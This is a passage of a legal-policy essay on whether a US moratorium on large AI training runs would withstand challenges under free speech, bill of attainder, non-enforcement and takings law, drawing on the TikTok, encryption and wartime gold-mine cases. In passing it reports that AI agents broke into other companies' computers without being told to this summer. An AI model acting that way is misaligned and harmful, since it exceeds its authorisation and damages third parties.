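The Act barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, but did not directly order the app to close. A company that broke this rule could owe up to $5,000 for each American user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. The Act named ByteDance and TikTok, and let the president add other apps under hostile foreign control after a public notice and a report to Congress.

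Congress also shortened the litigation. The Congressional Research Service explains that challenges to the Act had to begin in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rather than in a trial court. TikTok sued on May 7, 2024, and had lost in the Supreme Court by January 17, 2025. Ordinary cases often take several years to get that far. A moratorium could include the same clause, which would spare both sides long uncertainty about whether the law was valid.

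### What the courts said about speech

TikTok mainly argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in December 2024. Two of the three judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied, the hardest test, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and they held that the law passed. Chief Judge Srinivasan thought an easier test applied and reached the same result.

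The Supreme Court agreed to decide only the speech claim. In its unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law stands if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices chose this test because Congress was concerned with who could collect users' data, not with what the videos said. Justice Sotomayor would have held outright that the law affected speech. Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about the more lenient test but agreed that the government had a compelling reason to act.

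If training an AI model is speech, a question the next section takes up, the most useful part of the TikTok ruling for a moratorium's defenders would be the Court's deference to Congress's predictions. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to get the same information. The Court did not require proof that China had ever made such a demand. It gave "substantial deference" to Congress's forecast and asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Supporters of a moratorium need this kind of deference because they also want to prevent something that has not happened.

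They could claim it even without a foreign enemy. The rule comes from the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, about a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that many stations would fail without the law. The cable companies produced evidence against this, but the Court upheld the law 5 to 4 in 1997.

In the TikTok case, the Court gave the government's judgment extra deference because the law concerned national security and foreign policy. An AI moratorium could receive some of that deference if Congress relied on the danger that China would steal a model or that terrorists would use one to build weapons. The government would find it harder to claim deference based on the risk that an American company would lose control of its own system.

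### The record behind the prediction

Courts defer to a forecast by Congress only if Congress has evidence for it. The TikTok law contained no formal findings, so the justices looked for evidence elsewhere, mainly in a House committee report that described five years of official concern. They refused to consider the classified evidence the government had submitted. They also noted that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk from TikTok's data collection.

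Congress would have plenty of public evidence for a moratorium, including this summer's break-ins and the companies' own warnings, but many members and experts would dispute what it proves. The cable case shows that a law can survive such disagreement. A short freeze rushed through in a week would be more vulnerable in court, because no committee would have had time to weigh the evidence. Supporters should therefore hold hearings and publish a report before a crisis, as well as settling the text.

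The record should also explain why milder measures would not work. The Supreme Court noted that the government had not ignored less restrictive approaches already proven effective, and Gorsuch gave weight to the years of negotiation. TikTok's users had pointed to several milder bills that Congress never passed. The D.C. Circuit thought these bills helped the government, since they suggested that Congress had considered lesser measures and found them inadequate. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act might help the government defend a moratorium in the same way. September's voluntary accord is less useful so far, because there has been little time to see whether it works.

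### The option to sell

The law let TikTok keep operating in the United States if ByteDance sold it, and both courts relied on this option. The Supreme Court called the law a "conditional ban". The D.C. Circuit cited the option to sell when it rejected TikTok's claim for compensation under the Takings Clause, since a company that can sell its business has not lost all of the business's value.

An AI developer under a moratorium would have no such choice, because a new owner would not make a training run any safer. The nearest equivalent would be to let any company resume work as soon as it met a published safety standard. The Sanders-Casar pause offers less, because a company can do nothing to end the pause sooner.

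Foreign ownership is an even larger difference. The justices emphasized that their ruling was narrow and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A lawyer for OpenAI or Anthropic would quote that passage. The ruling supports Congress's power to act on a well-documented forecast, but it does not show that the Court would accept the same burden on an American company with no foreign owner.

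### What a law aimed at named AI companies would risk

Bills of attainder are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The English Parliament used them to execute or banish its enemies, and the framers of the Constitution prohibited them. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a congressional committee considered subversive.

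TikTok argued that Congress had done the same to it. The law clearly singled it out, so the D.C. Circuit asked whether the burden was a punishment. Courts look at three things:

- whether the burden resembles historical punishments, such as prison, confiscation or exclusion from a profession;
- whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment;
- whether the legislative record shows that Congress meant to punish.

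Ginsburg and Srinivasan agreed that TikTok's challenge failed on all three. The closest historical comparison to the forced sale was a restriction on the lines of business a company may enter, not a confiscation. Congress had imposed such a restriction in 1996 on regional telephone companies that it listed by name, and the same court had upheld it. The TikTok law was also meant to prevent a future security risk, and ByteDance could return to the market once it completed a sale. A few hostile remarks by legislators would not have been enough to show an intent to punish.

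A law ordering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name to stop training for a year would probably survive too, as a temporary restriction on one line of business with an obvious safety purpose. Banning them permanently would be riskier, because the companies could do nothing to end the ban. The risk would grow if the law described the Hugging Face break-in and then shut down only OpenAI, since that would look like a conviction for past conduct. The government would answer that past conduct is evidence of future danger. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that named Richard Nixon and put his presidential papers in government custody, because he was in a unique position.

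A moratorium that named executives would be the most vulnerable to challenge under the Bill of Attainder Clause, because barring a person from a profession is a classic punishment when Congress does it. The clause plainly protects individuals, though the D.C. Circuit has never decided whether it also protects corporations.

The Sanders-Casar bill mostly avoids the attainder problem by using a computing threshold. The threshold may cover only a few companies now, but others can grow into it and any company can get out by training smaller models. The bill's prison terms are not attainder either, because a court would impose them after a trial. A drafter should avoid defining the group by something its members can no longer change, such as having trained a very large model before 2026, because courts may treat a closed group like that as a list of names.

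TikTok also claimed that the law denied it equal protection, a guarantee that courts read into the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress may single out a company if the different treatment serves a proper purpose, and it found that TikTok posed specific risks. It contrasted the TikTok law with a 1980s media ownership law that in practice applied only to Rupert Murdoch, which the same court had struck down because only an accident of timing separated him from similar owners. A moratorium that named three AI companies and left out a fourth with an equally capable model would therefore need a good explanation, but one that set a general threshold would not.

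### Five orders not to enforce the law

TikTok lost in the Supreme Court on a Friday, two days before the law's deadline. Biden had already said he would leave enforcement to Trump, who would take office on Monday. The app went offline late on Saturday but, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), was back before many users noticed.

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making real progress. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026) lists five extensions, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. In letters that became public in July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi assured Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law,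 and gave up any claims the government might have against them. She argued that the Act could not override the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs.

No court has accepted that theory. The Constitution requires the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and no ruling against the government excused him from enforcing this one. More than four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber had supported the law, but Congress did not respond effectively. It could have withheld money or held up nominations, but Republicans controlled both chambers and few of them wanted to confront him.

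The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together took 45 percent of a new company, according to Nairametrics' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal approval* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. It still owns the video recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). The Act prohibits ByteDance and the new company from cooperating on that algorithm, but it lets the president determine whether a sale qualifies, and Trump determined that this one did.

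A president who opposed a moratorium could likewise order prosecutors to ignore it, promise companies that they would not be punished for violating it, and then declare its conditions met. He could justify this by saying that a pause would weaken the country against China, which is also a claim about foreign affairs. Trump delayed enforcing a law that his predecessor had signed, and a president would have even more reason to delay enforcing one passed over his own veto.

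Even so, the unenforced law had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, 2025, more than three weeks after Trump's first order, because the possible penalties were enormous and a later administration might try to collect them. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. A moratorium could put the same pressure on chip sellers and cloud companies by penalizing those that knowingly supplied a forbidden training run. These companies have large businesses to protect and less to gain from any one model than its developer does.

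Criminal penalties would deter less under a friendly president, who could pardon past violations. If prosecuted later, companies could also argue that they had relied on an official assurance that their conduct was legal, which is sometimes a valid defense.

### Who could sue to compel enforcement

Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Tan and Garrett Reid, are testing whether private citizens can challenge a president's refusal to enforce the TikTok law. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and they sued in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they are asking the court to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to investigate violations, as the Act requires. A former ByteDance employee later joined them and claims that he lost his job because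 of the sale.

The Justice Department replied that the challengers had missed a 90-day deadline. It also argued that they lacked standing, because plaintiffs in federal court must show that they were harmed themselves, and shareholders generally cannot sue over harm to their company. In July the court left these objections for the judges who will hear the full case. It had not ruled by mid-November.

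The precedents favor the government. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states complained that federal officials were not arresting immigrants whom a statute said they "shall" arrest, and the Court ruled 8 to 1 that the states lacked standing. Both opinions left open whether courts could step in if the government abandoned a law altogether. Trump's TikTok orders come close to abandoning the law, and an order suspending a whole moratorium would come closer.

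Members of Congress would also have trouble suing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Court held that six members who had voted against a law could not sue merely because it reduced their power. The House or Senate might do better suing as a body, but the Court has not settled when a chamber may sue the president over enforcement. As in a challenge to a pause that ended too early, the best plaintiff would probably be a developer that had obeyed while a rival kept training, though that developer might prefer to resume training rather than sue.

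Besides giving state attorneys general a role, Congress could depend less on the president by letting private parties sue violators. Rivals could claim damages for lost business. Congress could also copy the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies for cheating the government in return for a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that these plaintiffs have standing because they are pursuing part of the government's claim. Under a similar provision, an engineer who knew about a secret training run could sue without waiting for the Justice Department.

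The department would still have some control, because the False Claims Act lets it ask a judge to dismiss such a suit even when the whistleblower objects. Several justices have also questioned whether the Constitution allows private people to sue on the government's behalf. Damages suits by rivals avoid that doubt, because the plaintiffs would be claiming for their own losses.

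## The encryption cases of the 1990s and whether training a model is protected speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether writing or running software counts as speech, and in the TikTok case it only assumed that the First Amendment applied. AI companies fighting a moratorium would therefore begin by citing two lawsuits from the 1990s, in which professors wanted to publish encryption programs. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that foreign armies and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence.

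### Two professors who needed an export license

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in programs that fill fewer than four printed pages, and later wrote out the programs' steps in English. He asked the State Department whether he could publish all this. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" any of it, even the paper (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 9th Cir. 1999). He sued in February 1995. In June the department dropped the license requirement for the paper but kept it for the programs and the English instructions.

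In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department's rules treated putting a program on the internet as an export unless the author kept foreigners from getting it. Authors could send printed code abroad without a license, but they needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk. Officials judged each license application by whether the export suited "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president. No court could review a refusal.

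Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a license to export an electronic copy if it contained the restricted code. Junger sued without applying for a license.

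### What the courts held, and why *Bernstein* is weak precedent

Bernstein won in the trial court and won again on appeal in May 1999, by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this should not let officials license speech. She held that the rules restrained scientific expression without clear standards, firm deadlines or court review. But she called the holding narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, since most people who obtain it want to use it and have no interest in discussing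 it.

Junger lost in the trial court, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protects source code. The panel compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also gave the government more room to regulate than Fletcher had. It said that judges should consider what a program can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The panel did not decide whether national security outweighed that interest in Junger's case. Commerce had just changed its rules, so the panel sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones.

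*Bernstein*, the case AI companies would rather rely on, has almost no authority. The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999 (Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999). That September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The hearing never took place, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, and that March Bernstein asked to return to the trial court, in a letter archived by EFF, a digital rights group. By the time the case ended in 2003, a government lawyer had promised not to enforce several parts of the rules, according to Bernstein's press release, cr.yp.to's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

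The withdrawn opinion binds no judge, not even in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The trial judge's 1997 ruling, which the Free Speech Center's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls the leading case on encryption and speech, does not bind other judges either. *Junger* still binds federal courts, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and its approach is more favorable to the government.

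### From research papers to model weights

Even if source code is speech, a moratorium would restrict much more than code, and First Amendment protection may differ between stages of AI work. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write but not the weights that training produces. He is more cautious in the abstract, where he mentions only "some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the paper, describes it as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

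Published research is the easiest to classify as speech. A paper explaining a new training method is as clearly speech as Bernstein's paper was, and the Sanders-Casar pause would apparently leave such papers alone. Training code is nearly as clearly protected, because engineers write it in readable languages such as Python and use it to explain methods to each other. Mark suggests that judges might treat a company's private code differently from an academic's. That seems doubtful as a general rule, since authors don't normally lose protection by selling their work or keeping it to themselves. But a pause would only restrict running training code above the threshold, not writing it.

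The companies' claim is much weaker for the training run, because nobody hears or reads anything while chips adjust a model's weights. Writing for Brookings, Villasenor argues that companies may train on lawfully gathered data because the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information, including over the internet. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) partly supports that argument. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors, and it observed that both creating and spreading information are speech.

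*Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) is a problem for Villasenor's argument. Louis Zemel wanted to see conditions in Cuba for himself, but the State Department refused to approve his passport for the trip. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information, and that one could cleverly argue that almost any restriction on conduct reduces the flow of data. A pause would interfere with learning less than the travel ban did, because a company could still read its data, search it and train smaller models on it.

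The companies have a better argument in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 a year, so only a handful of large publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, partly because it singled out the press and partly because it fell on so few papers. Computing is to a language model roughly what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and a threshold of 10^25 operations also exempts all but the largest developers. The government would answer that Minnesota wanted only revenue, which it could have raised with an ordinary tax on all businesses. A compute threshold's exemption for small models fits the law's purpose, because those models are generally less capable and so less dangerous.

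Merely storing weights on a server is probably not speech. Mark compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, because engineers do not discuss billions of parameters one by one. He is wrong that *Bernstein* denied protection to object code, since the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that it expressed no opinion on the matter. The fact that people can't read the weights can't be decisive either, because no one can read a digital music file, and the First Amendment protects the song. But a musician chose that song, while nobody has chosen most of what a model will write, so the weights are not much like a recording of someone's message.

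Releasing weights to the public has a stronger claim to protection as speech, because researchers study published models and build on them. The closest precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did on a computer rather than any idea it expressed. The order also barred him from linking to copies on other websites. A court could treat the weights of a model that breaks into computer networks the same way.

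### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The First Amendment matters most once a company starts providing a model's answers to customers. Mark thinks courts will probably protect a model's text when a person uses the model to express something, much as they protect a campaign's spending on advertisements. He doubts that they will treat the model itself as a speaker. Readers also have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to make a written request before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them, even though the foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights.

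The early rulings on AI are mixed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with it for months, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

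Three months after Conway's ruling, a federal judge in California decided *Kohls v. Bonta*, striking down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election material. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The judge found that the law discriminated based on content, and gave Kohls's video the protection that political satire normally gets. The two decisions can be reconciled because Kohls had a message and used AI to express it, whereas Character Technologies had not chosen what its chatbot told the boy.

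The Sanders-Casar pause would mostly avoid this dispute because it would apparently let companies keep selling models they have already released. It would block the answers of models that do not exist yet, so a company would struggle to show which message the government had suppressed.

### The hydrogen bomb article and prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches an audience, through a court order or a licensing rule, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. Judges presume prior restraints unconstitutional because the public never learns what officials suppressed, and speakers may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers keep publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result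 in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

A trial judge found that the government had met this standard in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb, largely from public documents and interviews. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish it to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen, and the government can ask a court to stop its release.

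Judge Robert Warren granted the order in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war and end everyone's right to life. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article that November.

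Government lawyers would probably cite Warren's reasoning to defend almost any strict AI law, because he compared how bad the two possible mistakes would be and did not require proof that disaster was likely. But his ruling is weak authority because it was a preliminary order from a single trial judge, about a weapon whose power nobody doubted. Mark concludes that a law classifying AI research as secret would be the same kind of prior restraint, and that courts would want hard evidence of the danger.

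A ban on large training runs resembles a law requiring building permits much more than it resembles the order against *The Progressive*. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court used building permit laws as an example of general laws that do not count as prior restraints. An official could misuse such a law against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but the law itself poses little danger of censorship.

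The licensing system that would follow the Sanders-Casar pause is more vulnerable, because a company would need final approval before releasing a system to the public. If a court regarded that release as speech, it might require the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before theaters showed them. Under *Freedman*, such a board must decide within a short, fixed time, the exhibitor must be able to get a quick ruling from a judge, and the government must bear the burden of proof. Commerce's encryption rules failed the first two requirements. Congress could write all three safeguards into the approval process without weakening the pause on training.

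### The draft card test, applied to a pause

A court might uphold the pause without deciding whether it restricts speech too much. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The closure did not violate the First Amendment, even though it would stop the sale of books, because the law was aimed at conduct that expressed nothing. If a judge took the same view of a training run, the pause would need only a rational basis.

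If the judge decided instead that training was partly expressive, the likely test would come from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 7 to 1, holding that the government may regulate conduct that is combined with speech if its law meets four requirements.

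The law must be within the government's constitutional power. A pause would easily meet this requirement, for the reasons given in the discussion of the wheat and marijuana cases.

The law must also further an important interest. Preventing mass death is one, but the government needs evidence of the danger. The Sixth Circuit quoted the rule from the *Turner Broadcasting* litigation that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law must actually reduce them. The companies would say that human extinction is conjecture and that a pause would only let China catch up. The government does not have to rely on the risk of extinction, though. This summer's break-ins show that AI agents can attack other companies' computers without being told to, and preventing such attacks is also an important interest. But a lesser danger justifies only a lesser restriction. A judge who accepted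 only the hacking evidence might ask why Congress had not required better security during training and testing instead.

The government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. A compute threshold fits this requirement well because it treats a model that writes political essays the same as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies challenging the law might search the congressional debates for members who disliked chatbots' politics. O'Brien's lawyers made a similar argument, since several legislators had made clear that they wanted to punish war protesters, but the Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over some members' stated motives. Formal findings pose a greater legal risk than stray remarks because they state the law's purpose. Congress should base them on hacking, weapons and loss of control, and leave out complaints about propaganda or misinformation.

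Finally, the restriction on speech must be no greater than necessary. The Court now reads this requirement leniently, as it did in the TikTok case. A 120-day freeze on training runs above 10^25 operations would probably pass, since developers could keep selling existing models, publish research and train smaller systems. The Sanders-Casar pause is harder to defend because it has no fixed end and forbids fine-tuning. A company could reasonably question how barring it from fine-tuning an existing model to improve its Spanish would prevent a catastrophe.

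### Counting operations or judging what a model knows

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is "content-based", and it normally faces strict scrutiny, which is much harder to pass than the *O'Brien* test. Straub argues in *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, published in The Regulatory Review, that restrictions on AI use may violate the First Amendment for this reason. The argument is serious against a law about what models may tell people, but much weaker against a limit on computing, because an inspector can count the operations in a training run without reading the model's output.

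Suppose Congress instead banned any model that could explain how to make a nerve agent. An inspector would have to question the model and read its answers, and the information in those answers would make the model illegal. The Sanders-Casar bill comes close to this by listing the capacity to help design chemical weapons as a "precursor characteristic". A ban on systems that break into computer networks without human direction would be safer constitutionally, because it applies to what a system does rather than the information it gives a reader.

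Exemptions can cause the same problem. Congress might want to exempt large models built for medicine or weather forecasting, which would require officials to sort models by subject. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an Arizona town's rules on outdoor signs because they set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs. Drafters could reduce this risk by exempting systems based on how they work, such as those that cannot produce language or computer code.

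A ban on AI models that contain dangerous knowledge might still survive strict scrutiny. Mark points to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach two designated terrorist groups how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The justices accepted that the training was speech but upheld the ban 6 to 3. They did so without evidence that the lessons would lead to any particular attack, reasoning that help with peaceful activities could free the groups' resources for violence. Instructions for a biological weapon are far more dangerous than a lesson on petitioning the UN. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only work done with or for foreign terrorist groups and did not restrict independent advocacy. A ban on models that contain dangerous knowledge would apply to every American developer and affect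 users who had nothing to do with terrorism.

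## The wartime closure of gold mines and whether government must pay an industry it shuts

A moratorium that survived every free speech claim could still cost the government a great deal of money, because the halted companies could argue under the Takings Clause that Congress had taken their property and owed them its value. If the government seizes, occupies or forces its way onto property, that is a physical taking, and the government normally has to pay. A regulatory taking, which is harder to prove, leaves the property with its owner but restricts it so severely that the government still owes compensation. A pause on training would leave the chips with their owners, so the companies would have to claim a regulatory taking. The closest precedent is a 1942 order that closed most of the country's gold mines.

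### Order L-208

By early 1941 the United States was running short of copper, which it needed for shells, ships and aircraft. The War Production Board (the agency that directed the wartime economy) and its predecessor gave gold mines the lowest priority for new machinery. Copper mines then began to run short of workers because the army was drafting miners and other industries paid better. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, officials believed only the gold mines still had skilled miners to spare.

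On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208. Owners of nonessential gold mines had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop everything except maintenance within 60. The order exempted small mines, and mines that produced enough of the metals needed for the war stayed open. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison. The government did not occupy the mines or make the owners sell their equipment. The Board revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

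*Order L-208* (McKinney, 2018) reports that gold mining was the only US industry ordered to close during the war. Mine owners had already been fighting limits on their supplies for months. Errol MacBoyle, who owned the Idaho Maryland Mine in Grass Valley, California, went to Washington, where a military officer asked him, "Don't you want to win the war?" He told a Senate hearing that the government's treatment of the mines was close to confiscation, and that a neglected mine was difficult and expensive to reopen. A Nevada senator asked why the government was letting mining equipment go to South Africa, and was told that South African gold helped keep Britain solvent. AI companies would have a similar complaint if Congress halted their work while the Commerce Department kept licensing chip sales to China.

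The order did little for copper production. The U.S. Court of Claims found in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956) that no more than 100 gold miners took jobs in other mines and stayed for a year. The Board's mining experts had predicted something like this, since officials could not force gold miners to dig copper and war industries were hiring at higher pay. The army pushed for the closure anyway. It was considering lending the copper mines about 4,000 soldiers with mining experience, but it did not want to do so while gold mines were operating.

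The government later estimated that it might owe the owners $30 million to $60 million. Many never recovered, because wages and supplies cost much more after the war while the official price of gold stayed at $35 an ounce.

### Why the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay

The owners began suing in 1950 in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government. In 1956 the court held that six companies deserved compensation and left the amounts to be decided later. Three others lost because they could not show they had enough supplies to keep operating even without the order.

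Judge Littleton, writing for the majority, treated the right to mine gold and sell it at a profit as property. He found that L-208 had conserved almost no materials, because earlier orders had already cut the mines off from scarce supplies. In his view, the Board had deprived the owners of the only profitable use of their mines in the "unfounded hope" that the miners would move to copper mines. Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in *Central Eureka*, agreed that the Board had no authority to order the mines to close. But he wrote that it could forbid them to use critical materials, and that this alone would have shut them.

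The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1958, 13 years after the order ended. Justice Burton, writing for the majority, first noted that the government had never taken possession of the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court had made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that officials had seized to avert a strike. Under L-208, the owners kept their mines, and officials had made a considered judgment that gold mining wasted scarce workers and equipment. It did not matter to the Court that few miners had moved. Burton called the owners' losses "incidental" to lawful regulation, and he compared temporary economic restrictions with the lives that a country at war demands without compensation.

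Burton added in a footnote that the usual remedy for an arbitrary government order is an injunction, not compensation. An AI company that thought a pause was irrational would therefore normally have to sue to stop it, rather than comply for two years and then seek compensation from the government.

Justice Harlan dissented. He pointed out that L-208 was the only order of the war that, by its terms, made a lawful and productive industry shut down at severe cost. The owners had lost all beneficial use of their mines, and the government had got everything it wanted from them by idling the mines and putting the miners out of work. He did not think compensation should depend on the "ceremonial step of planting the American flag" on the premises. Justice Frankfurter also dissented, but only because he wanted the Court of Claims to interpret a 1952 statute about these lawsuits first. Harlan was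 the only justice to conclude that the Constitution required payment.

AI companies would use Harlan's reasoning, but it does not fit their case very well. The Board closed the mines because it wanted their workers, while the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill only want to stop anyone from training advanced systems in data centers. Harlan's argument would be much stronger if the government trained its own advanced models during the pause or used the idle chips at a national laboratory.

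### The Kansas brewer and wartime prohibition

The gold mine ruling extended a principle from the Supreme Court's earlier cases about alcohol. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Saline County, Kansas, in 1877, according to the facts agreed for his trial. In 1880 the state's voters amended their constitution so that making and selling alcohol would be "forever prohibited", except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The ban took effect the following May. Mugler's property had been worth $10,000 as a brewery but was worth no more than $2,500 for any other use. Prosecutors charged him over beer he had brewed both before and after the ban.

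It was not obvious that a state could shut down a business without paying for it. *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, published by Oxford University Press, recounts that in 1886 a federal judge, David Brewer, ruled for another Kansas brewer, holding that the state could not prohibit a legal business without compensation.

A year later, in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite view. The first Justice Harlan, whose grandson would dissent in the gold mine case, wrote for the Court that a state does not take property for the public's benefit when it forbids a use it has validly found harmful. The state does not acquire the brewery, and the owner may still use it for any lawful purpose.

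The Court applied the principle to Congress in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries Co.* (1919). Ten days after the First World War armistice, President Wilson signed a law banning the sale of liquor for drinking until the army had demobilized. The Kentucky Distilleries and Warehouse Company owned whisky made before the law passed. Justice Brandeis wrote for the Court that owners had been given seven months and nine days to sell their stock and could export the rest. The company complained that some of its whisky was too young to sell well by then. Brandeis called this an inconvenience caused by the nature of whisky, not a taking. Government lawyers might make the same argument about AI chips, which lose value quickly as manufacturers release better ones.

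On October 28, 1919, Congress extended the ban to any beer with at least 0.5 percent alcohol, this time with no grace period. A New York brewing company had a stock of 2.75 percent beer, which the Court had to assume was not intoxicating. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the majority refused compensation even for the beer on hand, calling the company's loss "merely a lessening of value". Justice McReynolds, joined by two others, dissented because he thought the war was effectively over.

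*Ruppert* would be more useful than *Hamilton* to supporters of a moratorium, who want to avoid a last-minute rush of training runs. It suggests Congress could start the pause on the day the president signs the bill. A model that a company had finished but not yet released would then be in much the same position as Ruppert's beer.

### When a regulation goes "too far"

The companies' best authority begins with *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). In 1878 a coal company sold the surface of some land in Pennsylvania but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink. In 1921 the state banned mining that would make houses subside. The Mahons, who lived on the land, relied on that law to try to stop the company from mining under their home.

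The Supreme Court ruled for the company, 8 to 1. Justice Holmes wrote that making it commercially impractical to mine coal had nearly the same effect as appropriating or destroying it, and that a regulation becomes a taking if it goes "too far". He gave no formula for deciding what counts as too far. Brandeis, the author of *Hamilton* and *Ruppert*, dissented because he thought the state had only stopped a dangerous use.

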